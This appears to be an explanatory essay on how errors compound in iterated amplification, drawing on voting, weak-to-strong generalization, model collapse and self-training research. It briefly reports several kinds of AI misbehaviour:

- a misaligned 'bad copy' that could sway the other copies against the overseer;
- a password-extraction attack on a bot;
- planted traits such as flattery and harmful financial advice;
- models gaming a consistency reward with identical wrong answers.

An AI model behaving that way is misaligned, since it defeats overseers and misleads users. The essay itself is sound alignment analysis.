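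The errors didn't grow out of control. The amplified process soon reached perfect accuracy on squares and cubes, and its accuracy on higher powers rose later. Accuracy dropped whenever the program moved on to larger puzzles, which the researchers attributed to the training schedule.

One reason is that five depths are few. Another is that δ does not stay fixed. The model keeps practising the easy questions while it learns the hard ones, so its errors on easy questions keep shrinking, and the hard questions inherit fewer of them. If δⱼ is the distillation error in round j, the bound is

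eₙ ≤ δₙ + (k·s)·δₙ₋₁ + (k·s)²·δₙ₋₂ + … + (k·s)ⁿ⁻¹·δ₁.

With k = 3, s = 1 and six rounds, an error in the first round counts 243 times and an error in the last round counts once, so it helps to learn the simplest questions extremely well. If every round had an error of 0.1%, the total would be about 36%. If the last round had an error of 0.1% and each earlier round had a third of the error of the next, every round would contribute the same amount and the total would be 0.6%. But the first round's error would then have to be about four in a million. A model can reach that accuracy on puzzles with exact answers, but it is much less clear that it can when predicting people's judgments, because people don't always answer the same question in the same way.

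### Policy iteration

Christiano and colleagues liken their method to dynamic programming, which solves a large decision problem by building on the solutions to smaller ones. Their method uses a neural network instead of a table to store those solutions. Researchers have proved how errors accumulate in another method of this family, approximate policy iteration. Approximate policy iteration estimates how much reward the current policy (a rule for choosing actions) will earn from each state, switches to the policy that looks best by those estimates, and repeats. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

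If no estimate is ever off by more than ε, the final policy's loss compared with the best policy is, in the long run, at most

2γε / (1 − γ)².

This bound is 180ε when γ is 0.9 and 19,800ε when γ is 0.99. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that the same bound is tight for value iteration, a closely related method, as others had already shown for policy iteration. In the paper's worst case, the errors at each iteration are placed so that a bad action looks as good as the right one.

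In value iteration, the error after each iteration is at most γ times the previous error plus ε, so it levels off at ε / (1 − γ), the same formula as before with γ in place of k·s. The other factor of 1 / (1 − γ) comes from acting on the estimates, because a policy that picks a slightly bad action in some state may pick it again at every later step. Scherrer and Lesner remove that factor by cycling through all the policies from earlier iterations instead of using only the latest. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the bound from 180ε to 18ε.

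Policy iteration resembles iterated amplification in that each estimate depends on earlier estimates and passes on some of their error. But the discount factor γ is below 1 by definition, while k·s may not be. Each estimate in policy iteration also averages over the states that might come next, and an average of several errors is never larger than the largest of them. When an overseer's verdict needs every subanswer to be right, the verdict can be more likely to be wrong than any single subanswer.

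The two error rates also measure different things. The policy iteration bound requires every estimate in every state to be within ε, while δ is an average over questions. To apply the bound to the transit model, a designer would have to know how wrong the model could be about any design someone might propose, however strange.

### Imitation learning

In imitation learning, a system copies an expert's actions one step at a time. Like a student model trained only on its teacher's text, it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the system makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε, because a mistake can happen at any step and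 affect all the steps that remain.

One of the paper's examples is predicting a sequence in which each prediction builds on the one before. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, its formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes. If the learner always received the correct previous item, the average would be 0.1.

One remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. The learner then trains on all the examples collected. This reduces the extra loss to about u·T·ε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only linearly with T. But if one mistake ruins everything that follows, u is as large as T and DAgger doesn't help.

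Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that plain copying can do better than the older quadratic bound suggests. They trained learners with log loss, a standard measure of error in predicted probabilities. Plain copying also achieves linear growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner can represent the expert, and one model handles every step. If the expert's behaviour varies, quadratic growth can be unavoidable without further conditions. The older bound still holds because it takes the error rate as given, without considering the number of demonstrations or how the learner trains on them.

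In iterated amplification, correcting the learner in its own situations means collecting verdicts on the questions that come up when the current assistants are used. The 2018 algorithm does part of this, because the model that imitates the overseer trains on transcripts containing the assistants' real subanswers, including their mistakes. This helps with unfamiliar questions but can't remove inherited error, because the teacher depends on the previous predictor, whereas DAgger has a fixed expert whose choices count as correct. The number u corresponds to s, since both are small when whoever is in charge can notice a mistake and recover from it.

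Learning from a fixed teacher in every round would limit inherited error. *Recursive Meta-Distillation* (2026) gives an example of a chain in which each model learns only from the one before it, and the error grows by at least a fixed amount in every generation. If every generation also learns from the original teacher, the error shrinks geometrically. But in iterated amplification the original teacher is the overseer working alone, who can answer questions about a single bus stop but not about a whole transit system. Learning from the overseer in every round would therefore work only for the easy questions, although errors on those questions also get multiplied the most.

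### Would a single amplification be safer?

Errors compound from round to round, so one suggestion is to have only one round. A very large group of people, or of models that imitate people, would work on each question, and a fast model would learn to predict the group's answers.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a tree has six levels of questions, with three subquestions at each point. A model could learn the verdicts at every level, every second level, every third level or only at the top, with people doing all the work in between. The table assumes that people make no mistakes, that δ is always 0.001 and that each round uses 10,000 questions.

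| Distill at | Rounds | Human steps per verdict | Human steps in total | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every level | 6 | 1 | 60,000 | 36.4% |
| Every second level | 3 | 4 | 120,000 | 9.1% |
| Every third level | 2 | 13 | 260,000 | 2.8% |
| The top only | 1 | 364 | 3,640,000 | 0.1% |

Halving the number of rounds doubles the human work and cuts the error bound to a quarter. Fewer, larger rounds may therefore be worth the extra effort, but using only one round takes much more human work.

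Models that imitate people would be cheaper, but their errors would compound again, this time within one large amplification instead of between rounds. If an imitator gets each step wrong with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one error in 364 steps is up to 36%, the same as with six rounds.

Supporters of a single amplification reply that nobody would need to run every imitator, because a model could learn to estimate what a whole group would conclude. Physicists do something similar when they treat a distant cluster of stars as one mass to calculate its gravity. But such a model is also a distilled predictor with its own error, and it needs examples of what large groups conclude, which are hard to collect. If it learns from small groups and then uses those estimates to learn about larger ones, training again happens in rounds.

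Even with enough examples, δ would probably not stay at 0.001, because learning the result of 364 steps at once is harder than learning the result of one. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) measured a similar trade-off in models that reason in steps. Leaving out intermediate steps in training reduced error amplification by factors of 92 and 181, but made the error at each remaining step larger. In the table, a single round would still have the smaller bound unless δ rose to 364 times its original value.

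Using several rounds may also have an advantage over a single amplification, because the effect of a bad start can fade in later rounds. This happens if k·s is below 1. Each round then carries forward only part of the error from the round before, so models that start with different errors move towards the same result. If k·s is above 1, later rounds make a bad start worse, which is a strong reason to use as few rounds as possible.

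## Can voting and averaging undo the errors?

If one wrong subanswer is enough to spoil a verdict, a round with three subquestions can triple the error. The standard defence against this growth in computer engineering is to run a calculation three times and take the majority answer. This takes three times as much computation and reduces an error rate of ε to about 3ε², because two runs now have to be wrong at once. An error rate of 1% becomes 0.03%.

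In October 2016, Christiano proposed something similar for copies of an AI model and called it reliability amplification. Here ε is the chance that a copy works against the overseer's wishes. A group of copies may take much more time than a single copy, as long as the group fails much less often.

### Three copies, a discussion and a vote

In Christiano's scheme, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an answer. Each copy then marks the proposals it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. If all three copies are sound, the answer is sound too. If two or three are bad, the group probably fails, but the chance of having that many bad copies is only about 3ε².

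The remaining case, with one bad copy and two sound ones, has a chance of about 3ε. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the scheme in the Alignment Newsletter, points out that picking one of the three proposals at random would choose the bad one a third of the time, which brings the chance of error back to ε (3ε × 1/3). To improve on that, the vote has to pick a sound proposal more than two-thirds of the time.

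If each of three proposals has a chance ε of being bad, and a single bad one has a chance q of winning against two sound ones, the group's failure rate is about 3qε + 3ε². With ε = 1% and q = 10%, that is 0.33%. The rate falls to the order of ε² only if q is zero, which Christiano considered the best case. He thought a vote would more likely divide the failure rate by some fixed factor.

A low q requires sound copies to agree. Sound copies will give the same answer to a sum, but two good transit planners may propose different routes. Christiano gives the example of a model that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If copies with different good answers can't agree on any of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

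Copies can sometimes recognise a good answer that they did not propose. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) had one language model write a response and six instances of the same or a similar model judge it. If fewer than four approved, the first model wrote a new response. Failures fell from 62% to 15.6% in a test where a user insisted on a wrong answer to a maths problem, and from 22% to 3.2% in one where an attacker tried to get a password out of a customer-service bot.

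This method works even with thousands of acceptable responses, as long as at least one of them gets more approval than every bad response. But some bad responses are harder to spot than others. In the password test, a calculation that treated them all as equally easy to spot suggested that a failure rate of one in a trillion would take 41 times as much compute as an unchecked response. Allowing for the differences raised the estimate to 160 times. Each test used a single prompt, so the results are weak evidence about other tasks.

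The copies also need roughly equal abilities. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could persuade them to adopt its proposal. Even if that failed, it could steer the group towards whichever of the other two proposals had a flaw too subtle for its author to notice.

Voting is harder to apply to a series of decisions than to a single one. Suppose three copies each have their own plan for a bus network and vote on the first route. The winning route commits the group to the plan behind it, which the other two copies may not understand well enough to continue. If they don't, neither can take over when the winning copy fails. Christiano's solution is for the copies to develop a shared plan that any of them could carry on. A plan shared by two copies would also be enough if the third could arbitrate between them after a failure.

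Discussion also leaves each copy less time to think about the question. A vote therefore makes the group more reliable but less capable, while amplification does the opposite. Christiano hoped that the two together would bring progress on both counts, which requires

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

One amplification adds ability Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′. One vote reduces ability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Offsetting one amplification's increase in the failure rate takes log R′ / log R votes, and the inequality requires those votes to remove less ability than the amplification added. If an amplification triples the failure rate and a vote divides it by ten, one vote offsets about two amplifications, so the scheme makes progress as long as a vote removes less than about twice the ability that an amplification adds.

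In the best case, a vote reduces the failure rate from ε to 3ε², which makes R equal to 1/(3ε). R grows as ε shrinks, so the inequality holds whenever the initial failure rate is low enough. Christiano considered the general condition quite plausible but not certain. He wrote that cascading failures could be a fatal problem for building a strong aligned agent out of weak ones if reliability amplification worked poorly.

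### The recursion with a vote

Suppose three amplified processes answer the same question independently, with three subquestions each, and one wrong subanswer spoils a verdict. If the assistants are wrong with probability eₙ₋₁, each verdict is wrong with probability up to 3eₙ₋₁. The majority is then wrong with probability up to 3(3eₙ₋₁)². Adding the distillation error δ and treating the bounds as exact gives

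eₙ = δ + 3(3eₙ₋₁)² = δ + 27eₙ₋₁².

The error levels off only if the equation e = δ + 27e² has a real solution, which requires δ to be at most 1/108, or about 0.9%. With δ = 0.1%, the error settles at 0.103%, whereas without a vote it reached 36.4% by the sixth round. With k subquestions, the limit on δ is 1/(12k²), which is 0.08% for ten subquestions.

A value of δ slightly above the limit is hard to detect because the error grows slowly at first. With δ = 1%, the error is 1.3% in round 2 and 2.0% in round 10, but 7.8% in round 20 and 83% in round 22. A bad start can also ruin a scheme whose δ is below the limit. With δ = 0.1%, if the error ever rises above 3.6%, it keeps growing because the votes fail too often to bring it back down.

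The overseer could instead take a vote on each subanswer. Three copies answer each of the three subquestions, so a subanswer is wrong with probability up to 3eₙ₋₁² and the verdict with probability up to 9eₙ₋₁². Each verdict still takes nine assistant answers, but the overseer makes one pass instead of three. The limit on δ triples to 1/36, or 2.8%. But voting on subanswers can't correct a mistake the overseer makes in combining them.

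Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, show how well frequent voting can work. Their system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. A language model made one move at a time. For each move, the system collected answers until one of them led every other by a fixed number of votes, m. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the wrong answer wins with probability

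1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵐ).

If each vote is right with probability p = 99%, requiring a lead of three votes lets through about one error per million moves, and requiring a lead of four lets through about one in 96 million. Voting makes things worse unless the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded badly formatted answers, because a formatting error may indicate that the reasoning is wrong too, and such errors may affect several answers at once. The puzzle has a known solution method and every move is either right or wrong, so there is no need to agree on one of several good answers.

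### Mistakes that copies share

Voting works only if the copies fail on different occasions. Suppose a share c of each process's failures is common to all the copies, while the rest are independent. The vote can't correct the common failures, so the recursion becomes approximately

eₙ = δ + 3c·eₙ₋₁ + 27(1 − c)²·eₙ₋₁².

When errors are small, the squared term hardly matters and each round multiplies the error by 3c, so small errors grow again once copies share more than a third of their failures. With ten subquestions, the limit is a tenth. More voters would shrink the squared term, but neither adding voters nor voting on subanswers instead of verdicts changes 3c.

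| Share of failures in common (c) | Largest δ that keeps errors bounded | Long-run error if δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93% | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 0.56% | 0.15% |
| 0.2 | 0.23% | 0.29% |
| 0.3 | 0.02% | keeps growing |
| 0.4 | none | keeps growing |

Experiments suggest that a language model's repeated answers to the same problem share many of their mistakes. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) gave 1,171 problems to two models. Each model answered every problem eight times with written reasoning and eight times without. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. On four-option science questions, this chance was 65% for the smaller model without reasoning and 77% with it. If wrong answers were spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would be 33%. On open-ended competition problems it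 was lower, at 14% without reasoning and 26% with it.

Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, but it also made wrong answers rarer. The share of problems that a model got right less than half the time fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. On a standard set of maths problems, the two effects cancelled out, so voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy with or without reasoning. If amplification has the same effects as reasoning, amplified verdicts will contain fewer mistakes, but those that remain will be harder to correct by voting.

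Althoubi's figures are not estimates of c. They describe how often wrong answers match, while c also depends on how often the other copies are right. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a measure closer to c, the correlation ρ between the errors of two attempts. N attempts then count as only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly equal to c, so a correlation of 0.3 would leave almost no room for distillation error with three subquestions. The researchers tried to make the attempts less alike by assigning them different strategies, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, but this did not help.

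Using different models does not reliably solve the problem. When the models tested in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Voting may therefore help a group of better assistants less than a group of weaker ones.

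Still, voting often helps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which voting raised a model's accuracy on school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points, and attributes the gain to nearly independent errors. But voting slightly lowered accuracy in *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), where a vote of three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single ordinary run. The runs tended to misread the same scenes in the same way, for example by counting one person twice across two shots.

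### Shah's objection

Shah objected that reliability amplification seems to require a small chance of failure on every question. When most copies fail on a question, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If each copy has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Althoubi, 2026) compared a vote of 64 answers with a single answer, using small language models on hard science questions. It reports that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for another.

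Christiano answers that his definition already covers this. He calls a model benign only if it is benign on every input, and his ε is the chance that a randomly chosen model is bad, regardless of the question. Questions that reliably cause failure belong to a separate problem, security amplification. Shah summarises its aim as making such questions much harder to find. He remained unsure what would cause failures unrelated to the question, since he expected a model to go wrong in response to a particular input.

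A designer who measures only a predictor's average error rate can't tell whether its errors are random or systematic. Suppose a predictor is wrong 1% of the time. If it has a 1% chance of error on every question, a majority vote of three independent answers reduces the rate to 0.03%. If it is always wrong on the same 1% of questions, the vote leaves the rate at 1%, and c is 1.

Voting can also remove some errors but fewer than the average error rate suggests. The earlier predictor that erred only on tunnels was wrong on 10% of tunnel questions but only 0.1% of all questions. If its copies err independently, a vote of three is wrong on 2.8% of tunnel questions, which is 280 in every million questions overall. A designer working from the 0.1% average would expect only about three in a million.

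### How distillation can remove random mistakes

Distillation may remove some errors without a vote. Suppose the amplified process judges whether transit projects will go over budget, and gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time. A predictor trained on enough similar projects will learn to give the right answer a probability of about 90%. It will make almost none of the random mistakes if it always picks the more likely answer, but if it samples from its probabilities, it will still be wrong about 10% of the time.

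Distillation works like a vote over many similar questions, and like a vote, it fails when mistakes follow a pattern. If the amplified process always underestimates the cost of tunnels, the best predictor of its judgments does too. In the recursion without a vote, each round multiplies the error by 3r, where r is the share of inherited error that remains after training. Distillation would therefore have to remove at least two-thirds of the inherited error to stop it from growing.

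Christiano noted a similar effect in reinforcement learning. If the overseer gives the wrong reward at random 1% of the time, the average reward for any action changes by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that maximises average reward should still avoid very bad actions. He added that reliability amplification may still be necessary, because no model learns to maximise reward perfectly.

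Richard Möhn, a software developer, set out to measure how much distillation helps. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to introduce overseer failures into Christiano and colleagues' 2018 program and find out whether iterated amplification always needs a separate step for reliability. He trained a tiny model on easy tasks, and it became more reliable than the amplified process it learned from. This was his only encouraging result, as the others either confirmed that he had understood the code or were useless because of mistakes in the experiments.

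Möhn had also planned to repeat the tests with reinforcement learning, but the project ended in early 2020. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he explains that Christiano had funded him for nine months and that two funds then turned down his applications. His experiment shows that a predictor can be more reliable than its teacher in this system, but it is too small to show how often that happens or whether the advantage lasts over many rounds.

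### Students that outperform flawed teachers

Researchers at OpenAI studied the same effect with larger models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on a task and used its answers, mistakes included, to train a much larger one. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

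(student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would also score 60%, and so would recover none of the gap.

Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers and over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, which is the task closest to predicting an overseer's judgments.

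The researchers attribute the gains to what the student already knows. A large model has learned a great deal about language before this training begins, so the teacher's answers only need to indicate which task to do. This prior knowledge may not be enough in iterated amplification, because amplified verdicts are supposed to go beyond what the student could work out alone. If the student knows nothing about tunnel costs, for example, it cannot correct the teacher's errors about them.

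Burns and colleagues increased the gains by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they differed from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On some datasets it helped little or hurt performance, particularly when teacher and student were close in size. On chess puzzles, training a chain of gradually larger models, each on the answers of the one before, worked better than training the largest directly on the smallest one's answers.

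EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the basic experiment with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student outperformed the teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. Rewarding confidence gave better results on 16 of the 21, too few to rule out chance. Removing the training examples where a simple classifier disagreed most with the teacher gave worse results than keeping them.

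EleutherAI also tried to remove more of the teacher's mistakes by having the student relabel its training data and training a fresh copy on the new labels. Two repetitions brought no consistent improvement. The researchers expected that after many repetitions the student might settle on whatever rule it learned most easily, even if that rule was unrelated to the task.

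## What happens when training is repeated for many rounds?

The drift that EleutherAI expected from repeated relabelling has a counterpart in people, which cognitive scientists study as iterated learning. Each person learns a language or a rule from examples the previous person produced, and preferences that all the learners share gradually take over. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to chains of language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*.

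### How shared biases grow

In the theory, every learner starts with the same prior P₀(h), the plausibility of each rule h before the learner has seen any examples. After the learner sees examples d, its belief in a rule is proportional to

p(d | h) × P₀(h),

where p(d | h) is the chance that the rule would produce those examples. The learner picks the most probable rule and uses it to write examples for the next learner. Ren and colleagues prove that after enough generations the chain settles on a rule at a peak of the prior.

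For example, suppose two rules for judging transit designs agree on 90% of designs, and every model is slightly biased toward the simpler rule. The first teacher uses the more complicated rule. A model that trains on 20 verdicts has a 12% chance of seeing none that distinguishes the rules, in which case it picks the simpler one. The complicated rule can't return after that, because every later verdict fits the simpler rule. It has a 27% chance of surviving ten generations. With 200 verdicts per generation, it would almost certainly survive. But if the rules differed on only one design in 1,000, such as a tunnel under a flood plain, the complicated rule would have an 82% chance of being lost in the first generation even with 200 verdicts.

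Ren and colleagues tested the theory on a puzzle in which a model works out which of five objects switch on a light. Each object either switches on the light, does not, or is undetermined, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. The models learned from examples in their prompts, without retraining. Over the generations, their uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero. The researchers also planted a bias by naming one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The models came to favor rules in which the screen did not switch on the light. When the examples gave only weak evidence, the probability they assigned to such rules rose close to 1 at five of the six bias strengths tested.

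Checking the rules between generations kept the chain closer to the original evidence. Without checks, the final rule correctly predicted an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight original examples, depending on the model. When a program tested each proposed rule against those examples, the average was 6.5 to 7.7. An overseer in iterated amplification would have no original answers to check against for the harder questions.

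The same bias appeared in preference training, where a model learns to favour the better-rated of two answers. A version of Llama 2 trained repeatedly on its own rated answers wrote longer and longer answers. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth without making the answers much less helpful. This remedy works only if the designer knows about the bias, and Ren and colleagues note that other biases will grow unnoticed.

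### Model collapse and the original data

Research on model collapse examines the same kind of chain without assuming that the learners follow Bayes' rule. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that indiscriminate training on model-written data causes lasting defects. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that the models stop producing rare events and their behaviour narrows.

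A bell curve gives a simple illustration. Suppose each generation estimates the curve's mean and variance from n samples, then draws the next generation's samples from its estimate. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is too small on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After T generations, the average variance is therefore

(1 − 1/n)ᵀ

of the original. With 100 samples per generation, 37% is left after 100 generations.

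The main reply is that developers can keep the original data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that chains that replace their old data behave very differently from chains that accumulate it, although even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions. To see why a little original data helps, suppose it makes up a share α of each training set and removes the same share of the inherited error. If each generation adds new error ε, the total error levels off at ε/α, which is 10ε with 10% original data and 100ε with 1%. With no original data, the error keeps growing. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly concludes that replacing all the original data forces collapse, while keeping even 1% changes the outcome qualitatively.

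Larger samples can also stop the decline. If the bell-curve chain starts with 100 samples and doubles the number every generation, the variance stays above about 98% of the original on average. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites a November 2026 paper on repeated estimation of bell curves. According to that paper's title, collapse is avoidable even as real data vanishes.

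*Context Collapse*, however, describes a proof that as little as 0.1% model-written data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the reply, because researchers use "collapse" for different things. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) applies the term to any model that does much worse than it would with the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a chain that levels off at a hundred times ε could count as collapsed even though it is stable.

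These chains resemble iterated amplification without the amplification step. Each model is trained to reproduce its predecessor's data, and nothing improves that data. Iterated amplification also has only a limited counterpart to the chains' original data, namely the overseer's unaided answers to easy questions.

### Seven traits, followed from model to model

Model collapse concerns the general quality and variety of a model's output, whereas *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a particular trait grows when models train on their predecessors' output. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

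The researchers trained a model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, flattery, contempt for humanity, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, or "misalignment", their term for a tendency to give harmful financial advice. In each cycle, the current model generated new data and the next model trained on it. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100.

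If s(M) is a model's trait score, M_seed the first model with the trait and M_j the model after cycle j, a run counts as amplification when

s(M_j) − s(M_seed) ≥ 15

for at least one cycle from the fourth onward. Here "amplification" means that a trait grows stronger, which has nothing to do with an overseer's use of assistants.

| Training method | Each cycle starts from | What happened to the traits |
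|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | The original model | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Imitating documents | The original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Imitating documents | The previous model | No significant growth |
| Preference training | The original model | Mostly did not grow |
| Preference training | The previous model | Often grew, sometimes to an extreme |

When growth did occur under imitation, it was fragile. Faith in luck grew in a chain that began with 24 examples of the trait, but faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle when the researchers used 26. They also reran cases of growth in chat training with new random numbers. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that kept the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 that retrained it. With more data per cycle, bliss persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

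If each round restarts from the original model, the trait passes on only through the previous model's text, which sometimes doesn't mention it. Each copy loses some of the trait. If each kept 90% of the trait's strength, about 35% would be left after ten rounds. Ren and colleagues' theory also predicts that the trait will fade in this setup, because every learner starts from an original model that does not favour it.

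In Roe and colleagues' preference training, the model learned to favour answers from the newest model over answers from the original. As long as the newest model shows more of the trait, each cycle pushes the model further towards it. Continuing from the previous cycle's model keeps the effect of earlier cycles, while restarting discards it. Continuing alone was not enough to make traits grow, since traits did not grow under continued training on the documents. Under continued preference training, bliss grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately and misalignment very little.

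Growth usually damaged the model's writing. One chat model that expressed more and more belief in luck ended up answering mostly in repeated emojis. Models given continued preference training stayed more coherent, but their sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying case because a model could become much more biased and still seem to work.

No slow process improved the data between cycles, so the experiment tests distillation without an overseer. An overseer might notice flattery and remove it, or like it and reward it. Christiano and colleagues' 2018 program trained its model continuously by imitation, which is closest to the document runs, in which no traits grew. A program that instead learned a reward from the overseer's preferences, and kept updating the same model, would be closer to the runs in which traits grew. Restarting each round from the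 original model would be a sensible precaution, but the model would have to relearn the answers to all the easier questions. The evidence comes from small training sets and two model families, so it is a weak guide to training on the scale of a leading lab.

### When models vote, check and revise between rounds

Other researchers improve the data between rounds, usually by using more computation on each answer. This makes their experiments closer to iterated amplification, though the model does the extra computation without an overseer.

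In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. On two sets of training problems, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On a third set of 17,398 problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, because identical answers earn the full reward even when they are wrong. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but the designer needs some problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

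*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that collapsed in this way. It correctly calculated how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water, 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models with the same kind of collapse kept similar scores on programming and general knowledge, perhaps because their reasoning stayed largely intact. An overseer could easily catch this failure, but only if the predictor wrote out its reasoning.

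A fixed set of questions also limits how far such training can go. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one copy of a model to write questions and another, the solver, to answer them. The question-writing model received the highest reward when half of the solver's answers matched the most common one. They then trained the solver on questions where 3 to 7 of its 10 answers agreed, using the most common answer as the target. The table shows average scores on mathematics tests.

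| Model size (parameters) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and every model later lost part of it. The largest model took the longest to decline. One possible reason for the decline is that the method selects questions on which the solver's answers differ, so an answer with only 3 votes out of 10 can become a training label. But training without this selection gave worse results, perhaps because it included badly posed questions.

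*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found another cause of the decline. The question writer avoided repeating itself within a batch but reused questions from earlier rounds, and many of its new questions had a different story but required the same method. Li and colleagues added a memory of past questions, compared questions by the programs that would solve them, and mixed old questions into the training. The 4-billion-parameter model then averaged 50.7 on the mathematics tests after three rounds and 52.6 after five, so the decline was avoidable, at least over five rounds. In iterated amplification, the designer would likewise need to make sure that questions that look new require different judgments.

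Some methods stop improving much sooner than others. In *π-Play* (2026), gains nearly stopped after the second round. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a model for interpreting satellite images improved from 63.2% to 71.3% between the first and sixth rounds. Its score was levelling off by then, but adding new data improved it further. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports a model that was still improving in its fifth round. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes early plateaus to loops that produce more data but nothing new to learn.

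### How much is missing without true answers

Gains on a test do not show how much better the training data could have been. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle, judged each solution repeatedly, and trained to prefer those it had judged correct. It trained on puzzles with two or three people and was tested on puzzles with up to eight.

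Over three rounds, the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3% and 44.1%. The last gain may be partly luck, because third-round results ranged from 40.4% to 44.1% depending on how strictly the researchers filtered the model's judgments. A single round with true answers reached 46.6%. One round with the model's own judgments followed by one with true answers reached 53.2%, so the model still had much to learn from these easy puzzles.

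Revision narrowed the gap for a larger model. A 12-billion-parameter model that criticised and revised its solutions before training on them reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for training on true answers. The same procedure did not help a 1-billion-parameter model, which often turned correct solutions into wrong ones. Distillation can pass on an improvement only if the slow process is good enough to produce one.

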